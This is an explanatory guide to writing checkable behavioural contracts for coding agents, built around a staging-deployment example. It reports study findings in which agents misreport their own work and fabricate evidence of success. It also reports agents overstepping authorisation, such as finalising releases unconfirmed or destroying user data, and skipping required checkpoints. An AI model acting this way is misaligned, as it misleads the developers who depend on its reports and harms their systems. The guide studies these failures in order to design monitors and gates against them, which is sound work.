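# Behavioural specifications and checks for tool-using coding agents

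## What a behavioural contract for a coding agent is

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop. It reads files, runs commands and calls services on a developer's behalf until it stops and reports what it did. A behavioural contract is a set of requirements for how the agent must act and report, written so that a person or program can check them against the record of the run. Each requirement is called a clause, and it specifies the event that triggers it and the evidence that satisfies it.

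The running example is a deployment. A user asks an agent to put a new version of a web application on a staging server, where the team tests it before customers get it. The agent uses a command-line tool to do this. The tool has to be installed, the agent needs a valid login to the right account, and the user has to have named the target project. The new version has to be running before the agent says that it is. These requirements are simple, but most of them can fail without an error message. For example, a tool with a saved login and a default project may send the right code to the wrong place and exit normally.

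### The agent loop

The model in a coding agent only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, runs the tool calls the model requests and returns the results, and it can also refuse a call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the working directory, and the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing a directory. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. One request from the user can lead to hundreds of calls. The cycle ends when the model writes a message without requesting another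 call, such as Bolin's example "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and control returns to the user.

Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, which packages the loop of its Claude Code agent for other developers, describes a small job. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model requests a test run and gets back three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and requests the tests again. All three pass. The model then writes that it has fixed the bug and that the tests pass. This report is true, and the evidence for it is in the previous step of the record. But the loop would have ended the same way if the model had skipped the second test run and written the same sentence.

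Stopping is therefore different from finishing, and GitHub's *The agent loop*, on the Copilot command-line agent, describes a separate signal for each. The harness always emits `session.idle` when the loop ends, but emits `session.task_complete` only if the model explicitly declares the task complete. In unattended operation, if the model stops without declaring completion, the harness prompts it to continue and instructs it not to declare completion early. This prompt makes a declaration more likely, but the mechanism doesn't check whether the declaration is correct.

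*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the dominant agent frameworks also end a step when the agent states in its output that it has finished. The paper's clearest example is an open-source harness that DeepSeek published in August 2026. Its documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

Vocabulary differs between harnesses. Bolin uses "turn" to mean everything from the user's request to the closing message, while Anthropic and GitHub use it to mean a single pass through the loop. A clause that must hold "within one turn" would therefore have two different meanings.

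### What the trace records and omits

The trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls, arguments and results in one run. In Codex, as Bolin shows, each tool call is an entry with the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. The output is another entry with the same identifier, so a checker can match every result to its call. Refused calls also appear in the trace. In Anthropic's SDK, for example, the model receives a rejection message in place of the result. For the deployment, the trace holds the exact deploy command with its options, what the tool printed, and the agent's closing message.

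Codex receives the model's reasoning encrypted, with a short summary. A developer therefore cannot check a clause such as "the agent must consider whether the account is correct", but can check one that requires the agent to call the tool's account command.

Long runs also lose history. When the prompt grows too long for the model, both Codex and Anthropic's SDK compact it by replacing older items with a shorter stand-in. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. For example, if a user named the staging project in the first message, the model may no longer have that name later in the run. Anthropic lets developers attach a hook, a callback that runs at a fixed point in the loop, to archive the full transcript before compaction. A checker should read this kind of archive or log, not the model's current prompt.

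Even a log can omit relevant events. GitHub's on-disk log keeps the `session.task_complete` event, which contains the model's own summary of its work, but omits the mechanical signal `session.idle`. Records can also be incomplete when an agent delegates work. In Anthropic's SDK, a subagent is a separate instance with its own context, and only its final response returns to the main conversation, so a record of its calls has to come from another source.

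The trace also omits anything the agent's calls didn't check. If the staging server crashes a minute after the deploy command exits, or the user switches accounts in another terminal, the trace stays the same. The absence of an error is weak evidence that the new version is running. A later request to the server that returns the new version number is much better evidence, but only for the moment of the request.

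### Design by contract

Software contracts long predate coding agents. Bertrand Meyer developed design by contract in the 1980s alongside the programming language Eiffel. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* explains it as a bargain between a client, the code that calls a routine, and a supplier, the routine itself. The client must ensure the precondition, which must hold before the call, and the supplier can then assume it. In return, the supplier must ensure the postcondition, which must hold after the call for it to count as done. An invariant is a condition that must hold for every object of a class, whichever routine has just run.

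Eiffel Software's example of a contract is for a routine that inserts an element into a table of limited size under a text key. The precondition is that the table is not full and the key is not empty. The postcondition is that the table contains the element, returns it under that key, and has one more entry than before. The invariant is that the number of entries stays between zero and the table's capacity. Eiffel can check these conditions as the program runs, but by default it checks only the preconditions.

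The printed code also unintentionally shows how a written condition can fail to check what it was meant to check. Its precondition, `count <= capacity`, allows a full table. The invariant already guarantees this condition, so the precondition can never catch an error. The condition that matches the prose is `count < capacity`.

An agent can be both client and supplier in such contracts. It is the deployment tool's client, so it must ensure that the login and the target are right before it calls the tool. It is the user's supplier, so it must provide either a running new version or a truthful statement that there is none. The user must also say which project is meant. An invariant for the whole task might be that the agent never touches the production server.

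### When the bound party is a language model

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) argues that none of the classical techniques transfer directly to agents that follow natural-language instructions, because their specifications are prompts rather than types and their execution is partly random.

Many of the rules an agent receives as prompts come in skills. A skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads for a kind of task. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) explains that the model at first sees only each skill's name and description, which take roughly a hundred tokens per skill, and reads the instructions if it judges that the description fits the task. A deployment rule in a skill can therefore fail because the model never loads the skill, or because it loads the skill but ignores the rule. Firm wording does not rule out either failure.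 The harness, by contrast, runs a hook whenever its event occurs, and a hook placed before a tool call can block the call. The two can work together, as in *VIGIL* (2026), which treats skill documents as the behavioural specification and leaves enforcement to a separate monitor.

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, notes that a model's output varies between runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make it always pick the likeliest next token, because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests. Song adapts the classical terms to this variation. Preconditions become required evidence and the caller's authority, postconditions become a class of acceptable outcomes, and invariants become prohibitions that software outside the model enforces. On this reading, the contract should accept an agent that confirms a deployment either by fetching a version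 page or by querying the hosting service. It should also accept an agent that stops and reports that its login has expired.

Song uses a strict notion of evidence. A failed lookup is different from a successful lookup that found nothing, and the agent may not replace either result with a default value. If the account query times out, the agent has learned nothing about its login. Song offers constructed examples and no controlled experiment, so the paper supports this vocabulary better than it supports any claim that such contracts make agents more reliable.

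*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) expresses the same idea mathematically. A contract is a triple C = (V, A, G), where V is a set of elementary statements about the tool-call trace, A is an assumption and G is a guarantee. A and G are formulas in a temporal logic over finite sequences, and each stands for the set of traces that satisfy it. A monitor evaluates the contract during the run and returns IDLE, ACTIVE or FAIL. An event inside the guarantee, such as a customer's refund request, can create an obligation partway through the run. The formalism suits clauses about order, such as one requiring a successful account query before any deploy command.

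A harder problem is that a coding agent, unlike an ordinary routine, writes its own report on how well it met its postcondition. Bhardwaj and colleagues assume nothing about the agent, and conclude that the contract has to be a postcondition rather than a precondition on the agent, judged by a party the agent cannot reach. Their checker runs from code the agent cannot modify and reads the files the agent produced. It never sees the transcript, because a persuasive description of the work could influence the judgment.

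This last restriction is too strict for a contract on conduct. The state of the staging server does not show whether the agent got the project's name from the user or guessed it correctly. Only the trace shows that. The worry about persuasion still applies, so it is natural to treat the calls and outputs that the harness recorded as evidence, and the model's own prose as the claim under test. This distinction is imperfect, because a model can run a command that just prints "deployment successful", and the harness will record those words as output.

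Preconditions also apply, in a modified form. The harness can test a precondition at each tool call, because every call passes through it, but nobody can impose one on the model's internal workings.

### Program specifications, tool schemas and conduct

A behavioural contract for a coding agent covers the agent's conduct. It can be confused with the program specification that developers already write, which covers what the program must do, for example that the application's login page must reject an expired password. Tests on the code check whether the program meets that specification. An agent can satisfy the specification completely and still break the contract by deploying the application to another customer's project. It can also fail to make the program work and still follow every clause of the contract, provided that it says the tests still fail.

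The other is the schema for a tool's arguments. In Codex, the shell tool's schema requires a command, given as a list, and allows a working directory and a time limit. A command that deletes files fits this schema as well as one that lists them.

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, measured the gap on a small scale. They distinguish interface misuse (the arguments break the schema), execution failure (the arguments are valid but, for example, the file does not exist) and semantic misuse (the call is valid but does not serve the task). They gave a model the same tools with either ordinary prose documentation or formal schemas. With schemas, invalid calls fell from an average of 5.39 per run to 3.72, and execution failures fell from 0.54 to zero, but semantic misuse rose from 0.93 to 3.03. If no call counts twice, that makes about 6.9 bad calls per run with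 prose and 6.8 with schemas, so the schemas seem to have mainly changed the types of error, with little effect on the total. The pilot used one very small model (half a billion parameters) that solved none of the tasks under any condition, so its rates are little evidence about current agents. The distinction does not depend on those rates, since a deploy command with the wrong project name can be valid under the schema and still not serve the task.

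### The four checks on the deployment

A developer can run each check on the agent's conduct as a gate, which can stop an action or a report before it takes effect, or as an audit of the trace after the run. Before the deploy command runs, a prerequisite check confirms that a suitable version of the command-line tool is installed and that the build to be uploaded exists. An authentication check identifies the account the tool will use, and an authorisation check then tests whether that account and the user's request permit a deployment to this project. The check on required user input looks for the project's name in something the user supplied, since a default setting or a plausible folder name does not count as the user's choice. If the agent reports that the new version is running, the check on the completion report looks for a result from after the deployment in which the staging server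 returns that version.

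## Deciding which failures to specify against

Every clause in a contract takes work to write and check, and a badly chosen one stops runs that would have gone well. Contract writers therefore have to choose which failures to guard against. Good candidates are failures that are common or serious and that leave evidence in the trace. Several studies from 2026 count coding agents' failures, but their methods detect different ones, so no single ranking is enough to make the choice.

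### Failures that developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 14,789 are chat histories that developers exported with SpecStory and committed to public repositories. The other 5,785 come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of command-line sessions from developers who opted into public logging. The study counts a misalignment only where the developer corrects the agent or objects to its work in the conversation.

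GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, then discarded nearly half of them in a second pass because the quoted turns did not support the claim. Two human annotators checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% to be genuine. GPT-5.4 also labelled each episode's form, cause and damage. On a sample that people had labelled too, its labels matched theirs 84% of the time on form, 72% on cause and 64% on the severity of the damage, so the findings on form are the most reliable.

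The study found seven forms of misalignment. An episode can take more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a stated constraint | 38.3% | Turns a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misreads what the developer wants | 27.0% | Builds infinite scroll when asked for pagination |
| Misreports its own work | 22.6% | Claims a deployment succeeded when the next turn shows otherwise |
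| Writes faulty code | 17.8% | Adds a test that expects 1961 where the function returns 1936 |
| Misdiagnoses the project | 11.6% | Blames stale settings for errors in specific source files |
| Does more than asked | 10.2% | Edits a slide when asked why it is in landscape format |
| Issues a malformed command | 2.9% | Uses Bash syntax in a PowerShell window that rejects it |

The causes of these failures can help in choosing checks. In 73.68% of the broken constraints, the agent had received a clear instruction and did not follow it, and the log showed no more specific reason. Some agents kept breaking a rule after repeated objections, so restating the rule in a prompt may not be enough. In 44.10% of the misread requests, the developer had left something unspecified and the agent filled it in with a plausible guess. A check on required user input addresses this failure. In 41.01% of the misdiagnoses,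 the agent acted before it had gathered enough information about the project's state, which a prerequisite check addresses. The log did not show a cause for 26.85% of all episodes.

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust, and in 8.44% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of these the agent had crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do. One agent finalised a release without confirmation. Another, working on a login feature, changed the cloud configuration in a way that recreated the application's pool of user accounts. According to the developer, this destroyed existing user data, and the agent's next changes would have deleted the pool again. Eleven cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are a good reason to check authorisation before the agent acts, even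 though such failures are rare.

Damage also spread further in command-line sessions than in code-editor sessions. Among command-line episodes that damaged something, 31.03% affected the state of the project (for example, a commit to the wrong branch) and 7.82% affected something external. The figures for editor sessions were 12.70% and 1.60%. In one of the study's examples, an agent deployed the wrong page to a live site, which is similar to the staging deployment. The two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the interface alone may not explain the gap.

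Over time, misalignments per user turn fell, while broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of those that remained. The share of inaccurate self-reports rose in both editor and command-line sessions, but neither rise was statistically significant alone. Command-line sessions had a higher share (26.66% of episodes against 20.36%) and became more common later in the period, so the changing mix may explain part of the trend. Because total misalignments per turn fell, a rising share also doesn't necessarily mean that false reports became more frequent. The overall share of inaccurate self-reports, which is more than a fifth, is a better reason to check completion reports than the trend.

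### What counting objections leaves out

A failure enters this dataset only if a developer notices it and complains in the chat. The dataset therefore misses small bugs that developers quietly fix in the editor. It also misses failures hidden by a false report if the developer believes the report and closes the session, as when an agent deploys to the wrong project and says that everything went well. Tang and colleagues expect the gaps to be uneven, since people are more likely to complain about a broken rule than about a minor coding error.

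Data on committed code show that much of what users reject can disappear without explanation. In the September 2026 release of their dataset, which has almost 18,000 sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that only 59.4% of the code agents produced survived into users' commits, while users left out 29.8%. These figures don't count hidden failures, because users can also discard code for reasons other than an error, such as a change of plan.

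The second pass in Tang and colleagues' pipeline also removed cases that a contract might cover. About 4,900 of the discarded records were claims that an agent had not done something, but the relevant tool calls could have happened outside the chat log. A checker with the harness's full trace could settle many of these. About 2,100 others described an action that nobody had requested or objected to. Many of these were probably harmless, but a clause that requires approval before an action applies whether or not the user complains afterwards.

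The objection rule also affects the findings on repair. Of the 9.33% of episodes that had a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.49% and corrected itself in 2.99%. An agent that repairs an error before the developer sees it usually produces no episode, so the low rate of self-correction is not evidence that agents rarely notice their own errors.

The shares are a rough guide to which failures developers complain about most, but they don't translate directly into failure rates. Tang and colleagues found 0.051 misalignments per user turn in command-line sessions, while Baumann and colleagues found users pushing back in 45.7% of turns. The two studies use different definitions, and one misalignment can span several turns.

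### Errors about what the agent knows

Benchmark tests can detect failures without anyone complaining. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks in isolated containers where automated tests on the final state decide whether the agent passed. The study combined seven models with three harnesses and kept only the 89 tasks with runs from all 21 combinations. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, then two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels.

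For each failure, the annotators looked for the decisive error, the one that in hindsight determined the outcome. In 57.9% of cases, this error was what the paper calls epistemic, meaning the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. A lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8%, and obstacles in the environment for 9.4%. The most common single cause was a false premise (30.7%), where the agent acted on an assumption it had not verified. Neglect of a stated requirement accounted for 14.9%. Epistemic errors made up 44% to 80% of failures in every combination of model and harness, so the finding does not depend on one weak system.

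In one run, the agent had to create a shared directory under `/srv`. Its first command failed with the message `sudo: not found` because `sudo` was not installed. The agent then ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research` and got the same message. The shell runs the command after `&&` only if the one before it succeeds, so the directory now existed. But the agent concluded that it lacked permission, created the directory elsewhere, and verified the permissions there. Catching this failure would have required checking the path, because a check of the permissions alone would have passed.

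These errors come early. The median decisive error was at step 7, and the median failed run was 27 steps long. By about step 12, half of the failed runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of failure came around step 16. The median gap between the error and the point of no recovery was only one step, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

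Another run shows how this delay arises. At step 2, the agent ran a command meant to find a repository and move into it. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong directory and discovered the problem only at step 23, when Git reported that it was not in a repository. A prerequisite check that used Git to look up the current repository's root before the first write could have caught the error about twenty steps earlier.

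The study also tested whether a general monitor could catch failures during a run. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given the first part of a run and asked whether the run had already passed the point of no recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but with only the task's name it caught 18.2% of the failures. Adding the task's core requirements raised this to 28.8%. The gain was much larger where the agent had ignored a requirement, from 3% to 22%. This supports writing requirements down for the checker, but even with them the monitor missed most failures and rarely gave advance warning. Narrow checks at fixed points may do better, but the study did not test them.

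A contract should not treat every error as a violation, because 71% of the successful runs recovered from at least one error. Before recovery became impossible, 92% of successful runs responded to at least one error signal, compared with 37% of failed runs. A clause that requires the agent to resolve a failed command before continuing would therefore fit the evidence better than one that stops the run. Runs that can no longer recover also need a check at the end, because 26% of the failed runs contained fabricated evidence of success.

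The models date from 2025 and passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks, depending on the combination, so current models may fail in different proportions. The benchmark also has no developer for the agent to consult, so it provides little evidence about missing user input. It scores only the final state, so an agent that reaches the right state by a forbidden route counts as a success.

### Omitted actions and forbidden actions

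A contract contains rules that require actions and rules that forbid them. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents break each type. Twelve models each attempted 60 coding tasks three times. Each task had several user messages, with rules placed in system prompts, tool descriptions, skill descriptions, project files or the user's request. This produced 37,616 pass or fail verdicts on 256 rules.

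The study sorts failures by the type of rule the agent broke. A shortfall means the agent omitted a required action or missed a minimum, and an overstep means it took a forbidden action or exceeded a maximum. Shortfalls made up 77.1% of the 8,440 failures and oversteps 20.8%, with broken preferences making up the rest. These shares do not necessarily mean that agents are far more likely to omit things than to overstep.

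Shortfalls outnumber oversteps mainly because the tasks contained over three times as many opportunities for them. The agents failed 6,507 of the 27,306 tests of rules they could break by falling short (23.8%) and 1,758 of the 8,443 tests of rules they could break by overstepping (20.8%). At these rates, equal numbers of each test would make shortfalls about 53% of the combined failures.

Even the remaining gap of three points is uncertain. A language model was involved in 86.8% of the verdicts, and when the researchers replaced it with another on a small sample, the two models' verdicts matched in only 62.1% of 116 comparable cases. Anyone writing a contract should therefore count its rules of each type before deciding which type deserves more attention. A deployment contract with twelve required steps and two prohibitions will probably produce more omissions than violations of the prohibitions,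 but breaking one of the prohibitions may do far more harm.

The two types also become visible at different times. A forbidden command appears in the trace as soon as the model requests it, so a gate can refuse it. An omission has no event of its own. An agent that has not yet queried its account may still do so, and the omission becomes a violation only when the agent requests the deploy command or stops. A clause that requires an action therefore needs a deadline. Agents often missed such deadlines in *AgentLens*, a 2026 evaluation of coding agents, which reports skipped or merged steps, work that began before approval, or failures to stop at mandatory checkpoints in at least 15 of 32 reviews of instruction compliance.

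Some rules only require what the agent would do anyway. Huang and colleagues identified such rules by running tasks with a rule withheld and observing the default behaviour, though they labelled other rules by hand. Every model did worse on rules that opposed its defaults, by 5.81 points on average. A specification writer can use the same method by running the deployment several times without the account rule. If the agent queries the account every time, that rule is less urgent than one for a step the agent usually skips.

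### Failures that the four checks miss

Wrong code can pass all four checks, since they cover only the agent's conduct. *BC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on a specialised language for business software. Of 505 attempts to fix bugs with Claude Opus 4.6, 176 failed. Only 5.7% of the failures were patches that did not build, and 47.7% were edits in the wrong file or the wrong part of the right file. A prerequisite check can require the agent to read a file before editing it, but passing the check does not show that the file contains the bug. Confirming that requires tests on the program or a reviewer who knows the code.

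Some agents fail without reaching an answer. *Pairing Matters* (2026) classifies 1,100 unsuccessful runs and attributes 35.1% to loops without progress or exhausted budgets, slightly more than the 32.9% with wrong or incomplete fixes. A limit on steps or spending can end such a loop but does not complete the task.

Security problems can also remain when an agent reports honestly. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026) traces 95 silent failures in agents' attempts to repair vulnerabilities. In 73 of them, the vulnerable code was already in the file the agent received. In one case, a second agent reviewed the repair and reported no remaining issues, although an unsafe setting was still there. A completion check cannot find what the reviewer missed, because it only confirms that the review took place.

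Bad advice is also hard to specify against, because a trace can support or contradict a statement that the tests passed but usually cannot show that a proposed design is poor. *Between the Commits* (2026) finds that, in one codebase written entirely by AI, Claude's responses were accurate 94.3% of the time when they reported or verified a fact, but 79.4% when they proposed a design fix.

The check on required user input has a similar limit, because it covers only the choices the author thought to list. The developer who asked for pagination and got infinite scroll had made a request that looked complete. A clause requiring the agent to ask about every possible ambiguity would catch this case but would make the agent tedious to use.

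Local records can help with the final selection. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with a misalignment, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% otherwise. Difficult projects and demanding developers may explain some of this, but recent sessions are still a sensible place to look for recurring failures. Not every failure needs a clause. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) reports on one developer's log of 118 agent failures. The developer fixed 57 by correcting only the affected document or record, while 38 led to executable code, such as hooks and scripts, and 23 to a written rule.

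### Matching failures to checks

The table applies the four checks to the deployment and to ordinary coding work. The last column shows when the necessary evidence can first exist, which may be long before anyone sees a symptom.

| Failure | Check | Evidence needed | Earliest detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, version or build is missing | Prerequisite | Output of a version command; a listing that shows the build | Before the deploy command |
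| Agent assumes it is in the right directory | Prerequisite | The current path or repository root | Before the first write |
| Agent ignores or misreads a failed command | Prerequisite | Exit status and output of the earlier step | At the next call that depends on it |
| Agent edits before reading | Prerequisite | An earlier read of the same file | When the model requests the edit |
| Agent omits a required step | Prerequisite, or completion report if no later action depends on the step | A successful call that performs the step | At the step's deadline |
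| Tool uses the wrong account | Authentication | An account query with the same login settings as the deployment | Before the deploy command |
| Agent takes a forbidden or unrequested action | Authorisation | The user's request, the account's permissions and the exact arguments | When the model requests the call |
| Agent guesses the target project | Required user input | A user message that names the project | When the guess first appears in a call |
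| Agent claims an unsupported success | Completion report | A relevant result from after the last change | When the agent submits its report |
| Code builds but is wrong | None of the four | Tests of the program's behaviour, or expert review | When a test or reviewer exposes the fault |
| Vulnerability remains after a repair | None of the four | A security test or review that covers the vulnerable code | When that test or review runs |
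| Agent loops without progress | None of the four | Step count, spending and repeated calls | During the run, once a limit or pattern is reached |
| Agent misreads a request that seems complete | None of the four | The user's reaction to a plan or result | When the user sees the plan or result |
| Agent gives bad design advice | None of the four | Expert review, or a trial of the design | When a reviewer reads the proposal |

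## Writing requirements as clauses that can be checked

"Be careful which account you deploy from" is sensible advice, but nobody can check it against a trace. To turn it into a clause, the writer has to decide before the run when it applies and which trace entries would satisfy it.

### Collecting the rules

Rules for a coding agent usually come from several places. For a deployment, for example, the system prompt might require confirmation before risky actions, the project's instruction file might name the account to use, and a deployment skill might list the steps. The tool's documentation might include the fact that switching accounts affects every later command. Copying each rule word for word and noting its source helps when two sources conflict and someone has to decide which takes priority.

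Many sentences contain several obligations. "Before deploying, run the tests, check the account and ask which project to use" contains three, and each has its own evidence. If all three stay in one clause, a failed check doesn't show which step the agent missed. Song gives each separate rule a permanent identifier. A retired rule keeps its identifier and its replacement gets a new one, so older tests and traces still point to the right rule.

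### Extracting rules with a model

A language model can do some of this collecting. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a model to list the rules in an agent's system prompt and tool schemas. These rules cover what the agent writes, the order of its actions, pairs of tool calls that must not follow each other, and permitted arguments. The model's instructions limit it to explicitly stated rules and require it to quote the exact sentence for each rule about order. One airline's customer-service prompt yielded 68 rules about output and 36 about order. Further model calls then compare a trace with the rules and give the trace scores from 0 to 100.

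Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 customer-service traces from three older models. The tool found at least one procedural violation in 48 of the 58 runs where Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the correct final result. Many of these violations were probably minor. AgentPex counted 449 cases of Claude writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, far more than any other violation the paper lists for that model. It also found seven cases of a much more serious violation, in which o4-mini skipped a required identity check.

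There is little evidence that the extracted rules are accurate. The researchers checked 13 reported violations by hand and found no false alarms, but a tool could still pass a check that small if about a fifth of its reports were false. They also compared ten extracted rules with the prompt and found that nine were faithful and one had lost the condition limiting when it applied. This kind of error could be harmful in a contract. If "ask before deploying after 6 p.m." becomes "ask before deploying", the check will stop every daytime deployment.

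AgentPex can also count one mistake twice, because the model may list the same rule under both output and order. Its output scores predicted task failure only moderately, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.680 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But predicting task failure is a weak test of the rule checking, because an agent can break a rule and still complete the task.

AgentPex reports some violations that don't come from an explicit rule, because it also predicts which calls a task will need and penalises agents that leave some out. In the paper's main example, an agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flight bookings but lost points for not fetching the records again afterwards, a step that came from the predicted plan. Fetching the records again is good practice, but the contract's author should approve it as a clause before anyone counts its absence as a violation. The author should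 also approve the extracted rules, which are useful as a first draft for a person to compare with the original text.

### The parts of a clause

Each obligation needs a trigger, a condition, admissible evidence, any exceptions and a consequence. Take the common rule that an agent must read a file before editing it:

- **Trigger:** the agent requests an edit to the file.
- **Condition:** the agent has seen the file's current contents.
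- **Evidence:** the trace contains a successful read of the same path, with no change to the file since.
- **Exception:** the file is new, so there is nothing to read.
- **Consequence:** the harness refuses the edit and tells the agent to read the file.

Without the exception, this clause would stop the agent from creating any file. Other gaps are harder to spot by reading, but fuzzing, which runs an agent on many automatically varied inputs, can expose rules that are still ambiguous.

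The evidence part should also cover lookups that go wrong. Song labels the result of each required lookup as resolved, empty, failed or stale. If the agent asks which accounts may deploy and receives an empty list, the lookup worked, but the list may be incomplete. Whoever writes the clause therefore has to decide in advance whether an empty list from that source means that nobody has permission.

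A program can check that a report contains a version number, but a person or a model has to judge whether the report is clear. Sharma and colleagues recommend separating these two kinds of rule so that each goes to a suitable checker. A numerical threshold can make a judgement look like a mechanical check. For example, a sample constraint in *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) requires a tone score of at least 0.7. A program can compare the score with the threshold, but another model has to produce the score first, and the framework leaves that step to the developer. Specification writers should mark such clauses as depending on a judgement.

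Rewriting a requirement can sometimes remove the need for a judge. For example, "Be careful with production" can become "never run the deploy command with the production project as its target". The new clause is easy to check but covers less, since an agent can damage production without deploying to it.

### Four common forms

Most clauses about an agent's actions fit one of four forms. In the table, i, j and k are positions in the trace, A(i) means that event A occurs at position i, and C is any event that cancels B. ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

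| Form | Example | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| A only after B | Install a package only after the user approves it | ∀i [A(i) → ∃j < i B(j)] |
| A only if B still holds | Commit only if the tests passed and no file has changed since | ∀i [A(i) → ∃j < i (B(j) ∧ ¬∃k (j < k < i ∧ C(k)))] |
| After A, B must follow | After starting a temporary server, stop it | ∀i [A(i) → ∃j > i B(j)] |
| Never A | Never deploy to production | ¬∃i A(i) |

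An agent can satisfy "commit only after the tests pass" with a test run from before its last ten edits. When a clause depends on a condition that can stop being true, the author needs to require that the condition still holds and list the events that make it false.

A checker can decide three of these forms as soon as the agent requests A. "After A, B must follow" requires a later action, so it needs a deadline. *MENTOR* (2026) sets that deadline at the end of the run. It writes its rules in linear temporal logic, which uses operators such as "always" and "eventually" instead of numbered positions.

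A clause may need to constrain the arguments of tool calls as well as their order. If an agent must check the distance between two cities before booking a flight, checking the distance between a different pair should not count. In *MENTOR*, the events include the origin and destination, and a solver tests whether the arguments of the actual calls are consistent with them.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller example in Agent-C, one of several policy languages built for runtime enforcement. A shop's agent must confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. The clause lets the agent fetch an order's details only after looking up the customer by email. The lookup must have found someone, and the order must exist and belong to that person. The check uses the shop's records to establish ownership, because the trace may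 not contain it.

The printed clause is also narrower than the policy, which lets the agent identify a customer by email or by name and postcode. The clause accepts only the email lookup, so an agent that used the name and postcode would follow the policy and still fail the check. Testing each clause on behaviour that the policy allows can reveal mistakes like this.

### The login clause on two traces

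The rule "deploy only if login succeeded and no account switch has occurred since" has the "still holds" form:

∀i [deploy(i) → ∃j < i (login(j) ∧ ¬∃k (j < k < i ∧ switch(k)))]

Here login(j) means that a successful login result appears at position j, since a login request alone does not show that the login succeeded. The two traces below differ only at step 3.

| Step | Trace that passes | Trace that fails |
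|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log in as `web-team`: success | Log in as `web-team`: success |
| 2 | Build the application: success | Build the application: success |
| 3 | List the build folder: success | Switch to `personal`: success |
| 4 | Request the deploy command | Request the deploy command |

In both traces, the deploy request is at i = 4 and the only login is at j = 1, so the checker searches steps 2 and 3 for a switch. The passing trace has no switch at those steps, but the failing trace has one at k = 3, which cancels its only login. The weaker clause "deploy only after login" would pass both traces.

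A program can keep a single yes-or-no value instead of searching the whole trace each time. The value starts at "no", becomes "yes" after a successful login and returns to "no" after a switch. The program reads it when the agent requests the deploy command.

In another trace, the agent switches to `personal` to download a private package, then switches back to `web-team` and deploys. This run fails the clause even though the right account is active. But an agent that logs in as `personal` at step 1 and deploys at step 4 passes, because the rule doesn't include an account name. A switch command that times out may still have taken effect, so the safest choice is to treat it as a switch.

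Both account problems disappear if the evidence is a successful query that shows which account is active. Any later login, logout or switch then cancels that evidence until the agent queries again.

### A deployment contract in four clauses

The contract for the running example uses this stronger form of evidence. It has one clause for each check.

| | D1: Prerequisites | D2: Account | D3: User input | D4: Completion report |
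|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The agent requests the deploy command | The agent requests the deploy command | The agent requests the deploy command | The agent reports that the new version is running |
| **Condition** | The tool's version is suitable and the build is up to date | The active account may deploy to the target project | The user chose the target project | The staging server is returning the new version |
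| **Evidence** | Output of the version command; a successful build with no source change since | An account query with no login, logout or switch since; the project's list of permitted accounts | The latest user message that names a project, matching the target in the command | A response from the server with the new version number, with no deploy command since |
| **Exception** | The user asks for a specific older build | None | The user's written project instructions set one target for all deployments | None |
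| **Consequence** | Refuse the call; the agent supplies what is missing or stops | Refuse the call; the agent asks the user to log in, or refers the deployment to someone with access | Refuse the call; the agent asks which project to use | Send the report back; the agent queries the server or reports the result as unconfirmed |

D1 and D2 each combine two conditions to keep one clause per check. D2, for example, covers both authentication and authorisation. In practice it would be better to split each clause in two, so that the agent can tell from a refusal exactly which condition failed.

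All four clauses depend on facts that can become outdated. Under D4, a new deploy command invalidates any earlier response from the server, so the agent cannot use a version check from before the deployment as evidence that the deployment worked.

D4 restricts what the agent may claim but does not require it to query the server. An agent that deploys and then truthfully reports the result as unconfirmed satisfies the contract. A team that wants to verify every deployment needs another clause, of the form "after A, B must follow", that requires a version request after each deployment and before the run ends.

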